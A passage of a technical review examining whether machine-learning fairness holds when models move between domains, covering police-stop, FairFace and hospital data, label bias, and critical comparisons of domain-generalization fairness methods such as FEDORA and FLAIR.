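| New York police stops, 2011 | Black, other | Person had a weapon | Queens 0.59, Staten Island 0.62, Manhattan 0.81, Brooklyn 0.85, Bronx 0.93 |
| FairFace portraits | Women, men | Aged 50 or over, or younger | Southeast Asian 0.39, Latino 0.48, White 0.49, Indian 0.58, East Asian 0.87, Middle Eastern 0.87, Black 0.91 |
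| Tagged photographs | Taken in North America, elsewhere | Indoors or outdoors | Before 1999 0.73, 2000–2009 0.84, 2010–2014 0.72 |
| Colored digits | Two background colors | Low or high digit | Red 0.11, green 0.43, blue 0.87 |

The police stop data are the closest to a real deployment, and in them the dependence differs widely within one city and one year. In the Bronx, the share of stopped people who had a weapon was almost the same for Black people as for others. In Queens, one group's share was 59% of the other's. The digit data can't show how much the dependence varies between real populations, because researchers chose the colors.

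A ratio can exaggerate a difference that hardly matters, though. Base rates of 1% and 1.7% have the same ratio, 0.59, as base rates of 30% and 51%. With the shadow classifier's error rates, the gap in acceptance rates would be half a percentage point in the first case and about 15 points in the second. The scores also don't show the direction of the difference, so two boroughs with similar scores could have opposite patterns.

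The stop data also depend on how officers decide whom to stop. If officers in one borough stop Black people on weaker suspicion than they stop other people, they will find weapons on a smaller share of the Black people they stop, even if both groups carry weapons equally often. This difference between boroughs is real for a model that assesses people officers have already stopped, and it could change as soon as the officers get new instructions. The same figures could be badly misleading as evidence of who carries weapons in Queens.

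This problem is more severe in collections of photographs. FairFace contains 108,501 portraits from sources such as Flickr, Twitter and newspapers, and Zhao and colleagues treat each racial group as a domain. The scores compare the ages of only the women and men pictured in the collection. Suppose that 30% of both women and men in a population are 50 or over, but that older women are half as likely as everyone else to appear in online photographs. Then 15 out of every 85 women in the collection, about 18%, would be 50 or over. The ratio of this share to the men's 30% would be 0.59, although the two shares are equal in the population.

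Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Face4FairShifts*, criticize splitting FairFace by race because they say such improvised domains often lack meaningful differences in image style or strong correlations between attributes and labels. Their dataset has 100,000 faces in four domains: photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. They paid 66 people to label the images for 15 attributes, including sex, race and age, with at least three people labeling each image. They measured the correlation between attributes and the ratio of base rates between groups in each domain, and found substantial differences between domains.

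These differences reflect real populations even less. The photographs show celebrities. Most of the cartoon faces come from a collection of about 5,000 characters, so the relation between sex and age in that domain depends on whom cartoonists like to draw. Most of the art and sketches come from web searches, so they depend on which sites the search engine ranks highly. The benchmark is still useful for testing whether a method works under a large change in dependence, but not for estimating how often such changes occur among patients or borrowers.

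The benchmark also uses a rule of thumb from employment testing that counts a ratio of at least 0.8 as fair. Whether a domain passes can depend on which outcome is treated as positive. If 10% of women and 20% of men in a domain are elderly, the ratio for "elderly" is 0.50, which fails, while the ratio for "not elderly" is 80% divided by 90%, or 0.89, which passes. The base-rate difference is 10 percentage points either way, so it is a safer measure for comparing domains.

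### The same place at a later date

The evidence is mixed on whether a hospital can rely on its own base rates from a few years ago. In the survey of medical care that Biswas and Mukherjee used, the base rate for white people was the same in both years. The scores for tagged photographs, where the groups are places rather than people, changed by only 0.12 across three periods. In Broward County, however, the difference between the groups' reoffending rates shrank from 16 points to 7 between 2013 and 2014, even with the faulty records excluded. Only about 930 people remain in the 2014 data, so chance may account for some of that change.

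Domain-invariant dependence is therefore a reasonable approximation mainly for one place over a short period, as long as the label's definition and the way people end up in the data don't change. Even then, it needs an occasional check. Across colleges, the differences at equal test scores may mostly run in the same direction, but their size is disputed. The assumption clearly fails between the boroughs of New York, and the census results make it doubtful between US states. In photographs from the web, the dependence reflects how the photographs were collected more than the people in them, so engineers have no reason to expect it to match the dependence where they use the model.

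## Whether anything else stays stable: evidence from hospitals

If two hospitals have different base rates, a fairness check from one will hold at the other only by coincidence unless something else stays fixed. The claim that error rates carry over depends on a stable P(X | Y, A), and the claim that calibration carries over depends on a stable P(Y | X, A). Many of the experiments behind these claims created their shifts by resampling, as Makar and D'Amour did with chest X-rays, so the required distribution was stable by design. Real hospitals also differ in their scanners, referral habits and how their doctors make diagnoses.

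### Testing what has changed

Schrouff and colleagues developed a method for finding what differs between two hospitals. Like Singh and colleagues, they add a variable for the domain, here called S, to a causal diagram of the task. An arrow from S to another variable means this variable's distribution, given its direct causes, may differ between source and target. If there is no arrow, that distribution is the same in both.

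The diagram implies which properties of a model carry over. For a model that uses both X and A, the conditions are:

| Condition | What must be the same in both places | What carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Y is independent of S given X and A | P(Y given X, A) | The chance of an error for a person with given features |
| X is independent of S given A | P(X given A) | The demographic-parity gap |
| X is independent of S given Y and A | P(X given Y, A) | The equalized-odds gap |

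The X-ray example with sites 1 and 2 meets only the condition for equalized odds, and the smoking example meets only the condition on P(Y | X, A). Singh and colleagues use such conditions to choose stable features before training, while Schrouff and colleagues use them to diagnose a model whose fairness has already failed to carry over.

The test for an arrow from S to a variable compares the variable's average at the two hospitals after weighting patients so that the variable's causes have the same distribution at both. Suppose the source hospital has 900 patients from group a and 100 from group b, the target has 100 and 900, and at both hospitals 50% of group a and 20% of group b are ill. Overall, 47% of patients are ill at the source and 23% at the target. Weighting each patient by the inverse of their group's share at their hospital makes the two groups count equally, and the average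 becomes 35% at both. The diagram therefore gets no arrow from S to Y, but it does get one from S to A because the group shares differ.

Because images have too many values to compare one by one, the researchers train a model to predict the disease and compare its outputs across datasets, after weighting for label and group. When they compared one dataset with itself, the test falsely detected a difference in roughly 2% to 8.5% of trials, close to the intended 5%.

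### Skin conditions in four countries

Their first application was a model that identifies skin conditions from photographs and the patient's age and sex. They trained it on 12,024 cases from a remote dermatology service with 17 sites in two US states, then tested it on 1,843 cases from Colombia and 21,661 from skin cancer clinics in Australia and New Zealand. The table gives the share of cases in which the model's top three guesses included the correct condition.

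| Age | United States | Colombia | Australia and New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 88.5% | 81.9% | 87.5% |
| 30–44 | 88.4% | 80.2% | 77.6% |
| 45–64 | 88.9% | 74.7% | 68.4% |
| 65–89 | 87.8% | 69.0% | 66.2% |

The largest gap between age groups was 1.05 points in the US, so an auditor there would have had good reason to call this model fair by age. In Colombia, the largest gap was 12.86 points. Chance is unlikely to explain this, because the difference between the oldest and youngest Colombian adults is more than three times its standard error.

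In both countries, however, the gap between women and men was about 1 point and the largest gap between skin types was about 6 points, although few patients had the darkest skin. Moving a model to another country can therefore make it less fair for one attribute but not for another.

The tests showed that the shift between the US and Colombia was compound. The Colombian patients were older, 3 of the 27 diagnostic categories differed in frequency among people of the same age and sex, and the images differed even after weighting for medical condition, age and sex. None of the conditions in the first table held. For Australia and New Zealand, the tests detected differences in 25 of the 27 categories.

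A gap in overall accuracy could appear even if error rates carry over, because older Colombians might have conditions that are harder to recognize. Results for single conditions are better evidence because they compare people with the same label and age group. For seborrheic keratosis, a harmless skin growth, the model's accuracy differed by at most 4 points between age groups in the US, but by 32 points in Australia and New Zealand, where it rose with age. If P(X | Y, A) were stable, these figures would match apart from chance and small differences within each age group. The US figures come from few cases, so the size of the change is uncertain.

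Adding the Australian and New Zealand cases to the training data roughly doubled its size but left a gap of 11.4 points between age groups in Colombia.

### Intensive care within one hospital

Fairness can also fail to transfer between units of the same hospital. Schrouff and colleagues trained a model on 17,641 patients from the medical, surgical and trauma intensive-care units of a Boston hospital and tested it on 10,442 patients from its two cardiac units. The model used data from a patient's first 24 hours to predict whether they would stay more than three days.

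Overall accuracy was about 79% in the general units and 80% in the cardiac ones, so checking it alone would not have revealed a problem. The accuracy gap between women and men grew from about 1 percentage point to 2.7. The largest gap between age groups stayed near 7 points, but different age groups were affected. For patients aged 45 to 64, accuracy was 78.8% in the general units, well below the figure for younger adults, and 83.2% in the cardiac units, slightly above the figure for the youngest adults.

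This shift was also compound, since age, sex, earlier illnesses and treatments all differed between the units. These differences are unsurprising because the reason for a patient's admission, which was not available to the model, affects nearly everything else.

The researchers then corrected the model for age in the general units, once for demographic parity and once for equalized odds. Each correction reduced the gap there to about 0.00001. In the cardiac units, the demographic-parity gap was 0.066 without the correction and 0.078 with it, a difference within the variation between runs. The equalized-odds gap rose from 0.05 to 0.16, and the accuracy gap between age groups rose from 7 to 11.4 points. The correction had adjusted predictions to a pattern of errors that the cardiac units didn't share.

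### What a test of stability can't show

The tests found no significant evidence for two arrows in the intensive-care diagram. The p-value was 0.45 for laboratory results and vital signs, and 0.18 for length of stay after weighting for demographics, earlier illnesses and treatments. These results don't prove that either relation was stable. Patients in the two kinds of unit differed so much that a classifier could tell the units apart with 87% accuracy from the variables used for weighting. Few patients were comparable, so the test may have had little power to detect a difference. Schrouff and colleagues acknowledge this and present their method as a way to find problems, not to establish invariance.

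Small samples have the same effect. Suppose a group's base rate is 30% at one hospital and 35% at another, and an analyst has data on 200 group members from each. A standard test would detect the difference only about 19% of the time. If the analyst ran 27 such tests and applied the usual correction for multiple testing, the chance would fall to about 2%. Sample size may help explain why the tests flagged many more categories in Australia and New Zealand than in Colombia.

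Another weakness is that the test compares weighted averages, so it can miss opposite changes that cancel out, however much data it uses. Suppose two equally weighted groups both have a base rate of 30%, and the rates then change to 40% in one and 20% in the other. The average is still 30%, so the test would find no arrow to the label, even though the gap between the groups had grown from zero to 20 points. An analyst can avoid this by testing each group separately.

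One of the paper's own checks suggests that its test can also miss real changes. The researchers shuffled the cases' labels at random and found no significant change in the images given the labels. They expected this result because nobody had altered the images. But after the shuffle, the pictures labeled "acne" no longer showed mainly acne, so P(X | Y, A) had changed a great deal.

The tests are also limited to variables that both hospitals record. They can't detect a difference in patients' living conditions, for example, if neither hospital asks about them.

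An analyst who wants to rely on stability can instead report how large a change is consistent with the data. Suppose each hospital samples 200 members of a group, and 30% are ill in both samples. The 95% confidence interval for the change in the group's illness rate then runs from a fall of 9 points to a rise of 9. With the shadow classifier, a 9-point change would move the group's acceptance rate by about 6 points. The hospital can then decide whether an error of that size is acceptable.

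### Chest X-rays from six collections

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied the question on a larger scale. They trained 3,456 models on 357,167 chest X-rays from Boston and tested them on five other collections, two from Bethesda and one each from Stanford, Alicante in Spain and Hanoi in Vietnam. The models predicted one of four labels: an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung or no finding at all. Fluid around the lungs appeared in 38.6% of the Stanford images and 5.9% of those from Alicante.

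Statistical tests showed significant differences between the collections in P(Y), P(X), and, for most demographic groups, P(Y | A) and P(X | A). This confirms that base rates within groups vary between hospitals, at least in these collections. The tests provide less evidence about the rest of the process. If more members of a group are ill, more of its images show illness, so P(X | A) changes even if the disease looks the same everywhere. Yang and colleagues did not test P(X | Y, A) or P(Y | X, A).

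They measured fairness by the gap between groups in underdiagnosis, the share of ill people whom the model misses. In Boston, ordinary models had gaps of up to 30 percentage points between age groups. Several correction methods nearly closed the gaps there with little loss in the models' ability to rank patients. One of them, DANN, trains a network so that a second network can't tell a patient's group from the first network's internal representation. For the "no finding" label, the fairer models had larger differences in calibration between groups, in line with the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues.

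Models that ranked patients well in Boston also tended to do so elsewhere, but their fairness in Boston was a much less reliable guide to their fairness elsewhere. For each of 16 combinations of label and attribute, the researchers correlated the models' fairness gaps in Boston with their gaps in the other collections. The correlation was 0.5 or higher in eight combinations, positive but weaker in three, and negative in five. It reached 0.98 when the label was fluid around the lungs and the attribute was age, so choosing a model for its fairness in Boston would have worked well for the other collections. For the label of collapsed lung, with sex and race combined as the attribute, the correlation was −0.50, meaning that models that looked fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere.

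In one case they split the change in the fairness gap into the changes for women and for men. A model trained at Stanford to recognize X-rays with no finding was about equally likely to wrongly clear ill women and ill men there. In Boston, this error rate was 3.9 percentage points higher for women and 0.8 points higher for men, which opened a gap of 3.2 points.

These results are strong evidence that a local audit isn't enough, but weaker evidence against the claim that error rates carry over. That claim concerns a model with fixed thresholds, whereas Yang and colleagues chose a new threshold for each collection, the one with the best F1 score, which combines the true positive rate with the positive predictive value. The best threshold depends on base rates, and the share of X-rays with no finding was 10% at Stanford and 40% in Boston. Even if P(X | Y, A) were the same in both places, a new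 threshold could change the gap between women and men. The drop in AUC that Karabayir and Akbilgic found for adults' heart recordings doesn't have this problem, since AUC doesn't depend on a threshold.

Changing base rates don't seem to explain everything, though. When Yang and colleagues rebalanced the test data so that each combination of age and race had the same size and disease prevalence, some gaps shrank but significant ones remained.

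The study also compared eight rules for choosing a model using only data from the training hospital. It considered only models that ranked patients nearly as well as the best one. Each rule's choice was compared with the fairest of these models on the new data, across 42 combinations of dataset, label and attribute. The best rules chose the model whose internal representation revealed least about a patient's group. They worked better than choosing the model with the smallest fairness gap at the training hospital. Among the training methods, DANN led to the smallest fairness gaps.

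The published p-values for these comparisons, as small as 10⁻¹¹⁷, exaggerate the certainty. A rank test on two sets of 42 results can't produce a value much below 10⁻²⁴, so the researchers must have computed these from their 1,000 random resamples, and drawing more resamples would have made the values even smaller. The 42 settings also aren't independent, because they share the same few collections. The rule is a promising default for chest X-rays, but hospitals have less reason to trust it for other tasks.

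A result by Jones and colleagues helps explain why the rule can work at new hospitals. They prove that when the test data come from the same distribution as the training data, if hiding group information removes anything an ordinary model would have used, some useful information is lost. Hiding it can help only if the link between group and label in the training data is absent where the hospital uses the model. If older patients are more likely to have an enlarged heart at both the training hospital and the new one, hiding age removes a valid clue.

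### Newer models and more hospitals

Recent foundation models, which developers train on very large datasets for use in many tasks, have not removed these problems. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* compares one such model with board-certified radiologists on five chest X-ray collections from several countries. The model consistently underdiagnosed women, younger patients and Black patients, and its gaps were larger than the radiologists'. The direction of the unfairness was fairly stable across places, so a hospital could expect the same groups to be at risk before it had any data of its own, even if the size of the unfairness varies.

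Results for brain scans are more encouraging. *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (2026) reports broadly similar AUCs across age, sex and race for four conditions, including cancer and dementia, in patients of one New York health system. The main differences were between scanner manufacturers on two types of scan, and most of the scans used for initial training came from a single manufacturer. If one group of patients more often goes to clinics with other scanners, the difference between scanners becomes a difference between groups. Similar AUCs also don't guarantee similar error rates at a given threshold.

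*Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found, using two large collections of intensive-care records, that adding data from other hospitals or departments sometimes made a model fairer and sometimes less fair. Many intuitive ways of choosing which data to add were unreliable. Combining added data with later recalibrating the model was important for improving results within groups.

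Local retraining can fall short as well. *Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility* describes a model for predicting prolonged opioid use that researchers moved to the US Veterans Health Administration. Retraining raised its AUC, but its benefit was still unequal for Hispanic patients, patients with earlier opioid exposure and patients with severe additional illnesses. The study examined changes in outcomes but not in features, so it can't show which of the two caused the remaining differences.

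Studies like these are still uncommon. According to the review *The role of multimodality in clinical disease diagnosis*, most studies of models that combine several kinds of medical data report only overall performance.

### When hospitals record the label differently

The label is meant to be the true outcome, but hospitals have only the diagnosis someone recorded. Jones and colleagues therefore separate the true condition Z from the recorded label Y and distinguish three ways in which groups can differ:

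- In a prevalence disparity, the condition is more common in one group, so P(Z | A) differs.
- In a presentation disparity, the same condition looks different, so the distribution of disease features given Z and A differs.
- In an annotation disparity, doctors or software label the same condition differently, so P(Y | Z, A) differs.

Each kind of difference can be legitimate or not, and *No Fair Lunch* gives medical examples of both. Alzheimer's disease is more common in older people, and a model should use that fact. But a skin clinic's records may show a different cancer rate in one racial group only because that group has less access to the clinic. Breast cancer looks different in women and men for biological reasons, but scans from one region may show more advanced disease because doctors there refer patients later. Doctors may reasonably consider age when they diagnose osteoporosis,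 but software that extracts labels from radiology reports may make more mistakes in Spanish than in English. An analyst can't tell from the data alone whether a difference is legitimate.

Annotation disparities are especially damaging for equalized odds, because error rates are calculated from the labels. At site 2, the shadow classifier has the same error rates in both groups. In group b, it flags 160 of the 200 ill patients and 80 of the 800 healthy ones. Suppose again that the doctors there miss half of the disease in group b but none in group a, and that the 100 ill patients they do record in group b all have shadows. According to the hospital's records, the classifier then detects 100% of the ill patients in group b and wrongly flags 140 of the 900 others, or 16%.

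An audit would therefore find a violation of equalized odds where there is none. If the hospital ignored one in five shadows in group b to lower that group's recorded detection rate to 80%, matching group a, the true rate would fall to 64%. This would harm the group that the doctors already underdiagnose. The condition looks the same at every hospital in this example, but P(X | Y, A) still differs between site 2 and a hospital with accurate records, because Y means something different.

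Biased labels also affect what a model learns. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers relabeled a quarter of one group's positive cases as negative before training, then tested the models on correct labels. Across 11 combinations of image collection and attribute, the harm depended on how easily a network could recognize the group from the image. The AUC for recognizing the group ranged from 0.64 for sex in retinal photographs to 0.99 for sex in chest X-rays. When this AUC was below 0.9, the mislabeling caused no significant loss of accuracy, because the model applied one rule to everyone and learned it mostly from correct labels. When it was higher, the model could learn a separate rule for the mislabeled group, and accuracy for that group fell more.

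Much of the evidence on fairness in new hospitals comes from chest X-rays, in which age, sex and race are all easy to recognize. The researchers could measure the damage from biased labels because they had kept the correct ones. A hospital whose own records contain the same bias would be testing the model against biased labels like those it was trained on. *No Fair Lunch* suggests that such a hospital may first have to relabel its data under one consistent policy.

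## How methods for unseen domains perform in tests

Relabeling records takes time and money, so a model that is fair at a new hospital without any local data would be useful. FEDORA, FLAIR and competing methods are designed to produce one. Researchers usually test such methods by holding out one domain. For example, they train on four New York boroughs, test on the fifth, and repeat this until they have tested on every borough. The most useful comparison for a hospital is with ordinary training, which pools the source data and minimizes the average error without any fairness goal.

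Zhao and colleagues compared FEDORA with 19 other methods on the four datasets whose dependence scores they published. The domains differ by color in the digit images, race in the FairFace portraits, period in the tagged photographs and borough in the police stops. Their main fairness measure is the lower of the two groups' acceptance rates divided by the higher, so 1 means demographic parity. The table gives this ratio and the accuracy, averaged over the held-out domains.

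| Dataset | Ordinary training | EIIL | FATDM | FEDORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored digits | 0.48, 97.2% | 0.34, 78.5% | 0.66, 95.6% | 0.71, 96.8% |
| FairFace | 0.51, 93.1% | 0.64, 87.8% | 0.67, 92.5% | 0.70, 93.4% |
| Tagged photographs | 0.80, 68.8% | 0.83, 66.0% | 0.84, 80.2% | 0.92, 83.1% |
| Police stops | 0.90, 59.1% | 0.90, 56.5% | 0.87, 59.7% | 0.97, 60.0% |

FEDORA has the best average ratio on every dataset and is less accurate than ordinary training only on the digits. EIIL is less accurate than ordinary training on all four datasets and also less fair on the digits.

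### How large the gains are

Results varied a lot between the domains behind these averages. On FairFace, FEDORA clearly beat ordinary training in several domains. When the held-out portraits were of East Asian people, for example, its ratio was 0.87 (with a spread between runs of 0.05), compared with 0.43 (spread 0.21) for ordinary training. The ratios were nearly equal for Latino people, at 0.58 for FEDORA and 0.57 for ordinary training, and for Indian people FEDORA's was slightly lower, at 0.48 compared with 0.50.

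FEDORA's lead over FATDM on FairFace is much less certain. The averages differed by 0.03, while the spread between FEDORA's runs was 0.17 for white people and 0.15 for Latino people. FEDORA's average accuracy was only 0.03 percentage points above that of the most accurate other method, which has no fairness goal.

Accuracy improved most on the tagged photographs, which the models had to sort into indoor and outdoor scenes. Ordinary training got only 40.5% of the photographs from before 1999 right, so reversing all its answers would have given 59.5%. FEDORA reached 62.6%, and it was also about 10 points more accurate than ordinary training on the two later periods. Most of this gain seems to come from handling changes in image style, because MBDG, which also trains on synthetic images but has no fairness goal, averaged 82.8%, almost as much as FEDORA. MBDG's ratio was only 0.74.

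On the police stops, every method predicted poorly who had a weapon. The most accurate was right 61% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. A classifier that can hardly tell the two outcomes apart accepts both groups at similar rates whatever their base rates, which helps explain why ordinary training already had a ratio of 0.90. FEDORA raised the ratio to 0.97, but this doesn't show that the method could keep a useful classifier fair.

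The results on the digits are hard to reconcile with the dataset. In the green domain, the base rate (the share of digits that are high) for one background color is 43% of the other's. About half of all digits are high, so if the two backgrounds are equally common, the base rates are about 70% and 30%. A classifier that accepts both groups at nearly the same rate must misclassify at least 19% of the images. Zhao and colleagues report a ratio of 0.98 and an accuracy of 97.9% for FEDORA. Both figures could be right only if one background appeared in less than about 8% of the images. FATDM's reported ratio of 0.92 and accuracy of 95.6% have the same problem.

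On the digits, the green domain accounts for about four fifths of FEDORA's average gain in fairness over ordinary training. The same results wrongly list one rival method's average accuracy as 95.6%, although its three entries average 78.1%.

### Which parts of a method help

Researchers often remove one part of a method at a time to see what it contributes, which they call an ablation study. Zhao and colleagues did this on FairFace:

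| Version | Ratio of acceptance rates | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full FEDORA | 0.70 | 93.4% |
| Without synthetic images | 0.58 | 91.7% |
| Without a separate sensitive factor | 0.49 | 93.1% |
| Without the fairness penalty | 0.42 | 93.0% |
| Ordinary training | 0.51 | 93.1% |

A fairness penalty on the source data alone made the model somewhat fairer in new domains but lowered its accuracy by 1.4 points. Training on the synthetic images without the penalty made the model less fair than ordinary training did. Combining the two worked much better than using either alone.

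Lian and colleagues found a similar pattern with their method, which aims for equalized odds. They tested it on celebrity portraits (CelebA), facial expressions (AffectNet) and online comments that may be toxic (Jigsaw). Their fairness penalty alone reduced the equalized-odds gap by 0.2 to 2.3 points and lowered accuracy by 1 to 3.4 points. A penalty for differences between source domains raised accuracy by 5 to 7 points but left the gap roughly unchanged. With both penalties, the gap fell by 6 to 8 points and accuracy rose by 4 to 6 points.

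This fits their bound on the gap in an unseen domain, which has separate terms for differences between groups and differences between source domains. It also suggests that a hospital group shouldn't expect much of the benefit to reach a new site if it only adds a fairness penalty to its usual training.

Lian and colleagues also ran FEDORA and FATDM on their datasets. They belong to a different research group from FEDORA's developers, but they were promoting a rival method. The table gives accuracy and the equalized-odds gap in points.

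| Dataset | Ordinary training | FEDORA | FATDM | Lian and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 82.8%, 14.2 | 85.7%, 10.6 | 85.4%, 10.9 | 88.7%, 8.2 |
| AffectNet | 62.8%, 15.0 | 65.8%, 10.2 | 65.6%, 9.8 | 68.9%, 8.4 |
| Jigsaw | 82.4%, 17.8 | 84.4%, 12.6 | 85.7%, 12.3 | 86.3%, 9.7 |

All three specialized methods beat ordinary training on both measures, which is probably the best evidence that training for unseen domains can work. However, FEDORA no longer leads FATDM, which has the smaller gap on two of the three datasets. The differences are all below half a point.

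### What fairness costs in accuracy

Fairness and accuracy improved together in these tests partly because the fairness measure was equalized odds, which a perfect classifier satisfies. Demographic parity conflicts with accuracy when base rates differ between groups, and this conflict appears in tests that aim for demographic parity.

Zhao and colleagues made FEDORA's allowance for unfairness ten times larger on each dataset. Accuracy rose from 83.1% to 88.7% on the tagged photographs and from 60.0% to 61.7% on the police stops, while the ratio fell from 0.92 to 0.88 and from 0.97 to 0.86, respectively. With the larger allowance, FEDORA was about as fair as ordinary training on the digits and on FairFace, and less fair on the police stops. Its advantage in parity therefore depends heavily on the allowance chosen.

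FLAIR reduced accuracy more clearly. Li and colleagues tested it on digits that they had colored red or green and rotated by a different angle in each domain. Averaged over six angles, the gap in acceptance rates between colors was 22.1 points with ordinary training and 15.7 with FLAIR, but accuracy fell from 96.6% to 91.9%. If the two colors are equally common, changing the ordinary model's answers for 6.4% of the images of one color could narrow the gap by the same 6.4 points. That would affect 3.2% of all images and so lower accuracy by at most 3.2 points, less than the 4.7 points that FLAIR lost. Unlike FLAIR, this method requires unlabeled images from the new domain to see which color the model accepts more often. FLAIR also gave more consistent predictions for similar images, which is one of its aims.

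On the rotated digits, FATDM had a gap of 16.5 points and an accuracy of 91.8%, almost as good as FLAIR's results. Unlike Zhao and colleagues, Li and colleagues labeled each police stop by whether officers frisked the person and grouped people as women or men.

| Held-out borough | Ordinary training | FATDM | FLAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brooklyn | 62.6%, gap 14 points | 60.1%, gap 9 points | 58.1%, gap 10 points |
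| Queens | 61.5%, gap 11 points | 58.5%, gap 5 points | 60.8%, gap 3 points |
| Manhattan | 60.6%, gap 13 points | 57.0%, gap 12 points | 58.1%, gap 10 points |

FLAIR narrowed the gap in all three boroughs but lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 4.5 points. EIIL reduced the gap to 4 points in Manhattan, but its accuracy there was only 53.1%.

Jones and colleagues' proof gives a reason to expect such losses, since the group still helps predict the label in most of these held-out domains. A company might accept the loss because it considers parity right in itself, but it shouldn't expect parity to improve accuracy.

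### A constant answer can win

Lin and colleagues compared six methods on *Face4FairShifts*, a dataset they built. They held out photographs, art, cartoons and sketches in turn. The label was whether a face looked elderly, and the sensitive attribute was sex in one test and race in the other. The equalized-odds gap in the table is the sum of the gaps in true and false positive rates. FCR is An and colleagues' method, and FVAE is designed to separate group information from the rest of an image.

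| Method | Accuracy, sex test | Gap, sex test | Accuracy, race test | Gap, race test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCR | 78.9% | 14.3 points | 72.3% | 16.9 points |
| EIIL | 76.1% | 15.2 points | 69.1% | 15.3 points |
| FVAE | 74.6% | 15.4 points | 72.8% | 17.7 points |
| FATDM | 81.4% | 15.2 points | 73.3% | 14.5 points |
| FLAIR | 82.3% | 14.8 points | 74.2% | 15.1 points |
| FEDORA | 82.2% | 13.2 points | 74.5% | 14.6 points |

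FEDORA also had the smallest gap in acceptance rates in both tests, at 12.5 and 16.0 points, but FLAIR was within half a point each time. Two of the dataset's creators also developed FEDORA, and three developed FLAIR, so these results aren't an independent check on either method.

The comparison doesn't include ordinary training. In a separate test on the same dataset, Lin and colleagues measured only how accurately models recognized age in a new domain, and ordinary training reached 88.0%. If both tests used the same label, as their description suggests, the six methods were 6 to 19 points less accurate than ordinary training.

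Even 88% accuracy is less impressive than it sounds. Another method in that test was 88.2% accurate but had an F1 score of only 3.75 out of 100. F1 is twice the number of true positives, divided by the sum of that doubled number and the number of errors. With errors on 11.8% of the images, true positives can make up only about 0.2%, so at most about 12% of the faces are elderly. A rule that calls nobody elderly would therefore be at least about 88% accurate, and it would have no gap between groups in acceptance rates or error rates.

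This useless rule scores better than all six methods on the measures in the table. The methods may well recognize far more elderly faces, but accuracy and fairness gaps can't show that when the label is rare. Diseases are often rare too, so a hospital reading such a comparison should also ask for each group's true positive rate.

### The same method in different papers

Zhao and colleagues and Lin and colleagues both tested several of these methods on FairFace, with race as the domain, sex as the sensitive attribute and an age of 50 as the cutoff for the label. Their average accuracies still differ:

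| Method | Zhao and colleagues | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| FCR | 83.7% | 87.4% |
| EIIL | 87.8% | 82.1% |
| FATDM | 92.5% | 91.3% |
| FEDORA | 93.4% | 92.4% |

EIIL is 4 points more accurate than FCR in one paper and 5 points less accurate in the other. Their order on demographic parity also reverses. Zhao and colleagues found EIIL fairer, while Lin and colleagues measured a gap of 15.1 points for EIIL and 10.2 for FCR. These differences between papers are far larger than FEDORA's 0.3-point lead in accuracy over ordinary training on this dataset. FEDORA and FATDM still come first and second in both papers, so the broad ranking is more stable than the figures.

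FATDM's results on the police stops also depend on the label and the sensitive attribute. It was less fair than ordinary training when the label was whether the person had a weapon and the groups were defined by race. It was fairer in all three boroughs above when the label was whether the person was frisked and the groups were women and men. Neither result shows how the method would do with another label or attribute.

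### Choosing settings without the target

Zhao and colleagues chose settings for their method, such as the weight on fairness and the length of training, by holding out one of the source domains, which requires no data from the target. The chosen settings varied widely with the target. The best training length for FEDORA was 500 steps for the Bronx and 8,000 for Staten Island, and for the digits it ranged from 500 to 7,000. Such differences can be legitimate, since each target leaves a different set of source domains. They also suggest that the right setting for one new site may be wrong for another, and holding out a source helps in choosing settings only if that source resembles the target.

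Lian and colleagues' comparison relies more on the test domain. They tried 100 weights on fairness and reported the result with the best balance between accuracy and fairness. They describe calculating this balance from results on the test domain, which a hospital without labeled data couldn't do. Ordinary training had only one setting, so the procedure favors methods with an adjustable weight.

They argue that the people who use a model should decide how much accuracy to trade for fairness, so comparisons should cover the whole range of trade-offs. Their method had the best range on all three datasets. This is a reasonable way to compare methods, but a hospital still has to pick one weight before it knows what trade-off that weight will produce for its own patients.

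In the main AffectNet test, they trained on faces aged 30 or over and tested on children under 10. To check whether their results depended on that choice of domains, they also tested on people aged 70 or over. Their method still had the smallest equalized-odds gap, at 6.0 points, compared with 7.5 for FATDM and 8.5 for FEDORA. Its accuracy was 68.1%, 0.2 points above FATDM's, a difference within the reported spread.

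### What the held-out domains represent

Testing on a new racial or age group is different from testing on a new hospital. Training on six racial groups and testing on the seventh shows how a model handles people missing from its training data, which is a real problem. But the FairFace tests measure fairness only between women and men within each racial group. A model that marked 5% of both women and men as older in one racial group and 20% of both in another would get a perfect fairness score in each domain, even if the two racial groups had the same ages.

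Another weakness of the digit tests is that the researchers made the shifts themselves. A digit's shape determines its label, and the colors are separate from the shape, which is close to what FEDORA assumes about all images. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that FEDORA may not work well when the hidden factors are related to each other. They often would be in a chest X-ray, for instance if a disease looked different in women and men. The best reply to this concern is that FEDORA also did well on portraits, photographs and police records, which nobody had altered to suit it.

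Artificial shifts can also be hard to interpret. Li and colleagues say they set the correlation between color and label to 0.1 at one angle and 0.5 at another. A model that is 98% accurate should have a gap in acceptance rates between colors close to the difference in their base rates, so the gap should be larger at the second angle. With ordinary training, the gap was 35 points at the first angle and 15 at the second. The actual link between color and label therefore probably didn't match the stated correlations, and the test can't show how FLAIR's performance varies with that link.

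None of the datasets in these comparisons comes from a hospital, so the results can't show whether these methods would do better than the simpler correction that failed when Schrouff and colleagues moved a model between intensive-care units. A direct test would be to train these methods on data from several hospitals, fix every setting in advance, and report each group's true positive rate at a hospital that supplied no training data.

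## What rules and practice ask of a model moved to a new place

Companies sell models to hospitals and employers without waiting for such a test, and lawmakers have begun to set conditions on the data used to build and check these models. The European Union's AI Act requires data that fit the setting where a model will be used, which is consistent with the view that the link between sensitive attributes and labels differs between domains. New York City's law on hiring software sometimes lets an employer rely on results from other employers. Those results carry over only if the software receives similar data about each group's applicants at every employer.

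### Data that fit the setting

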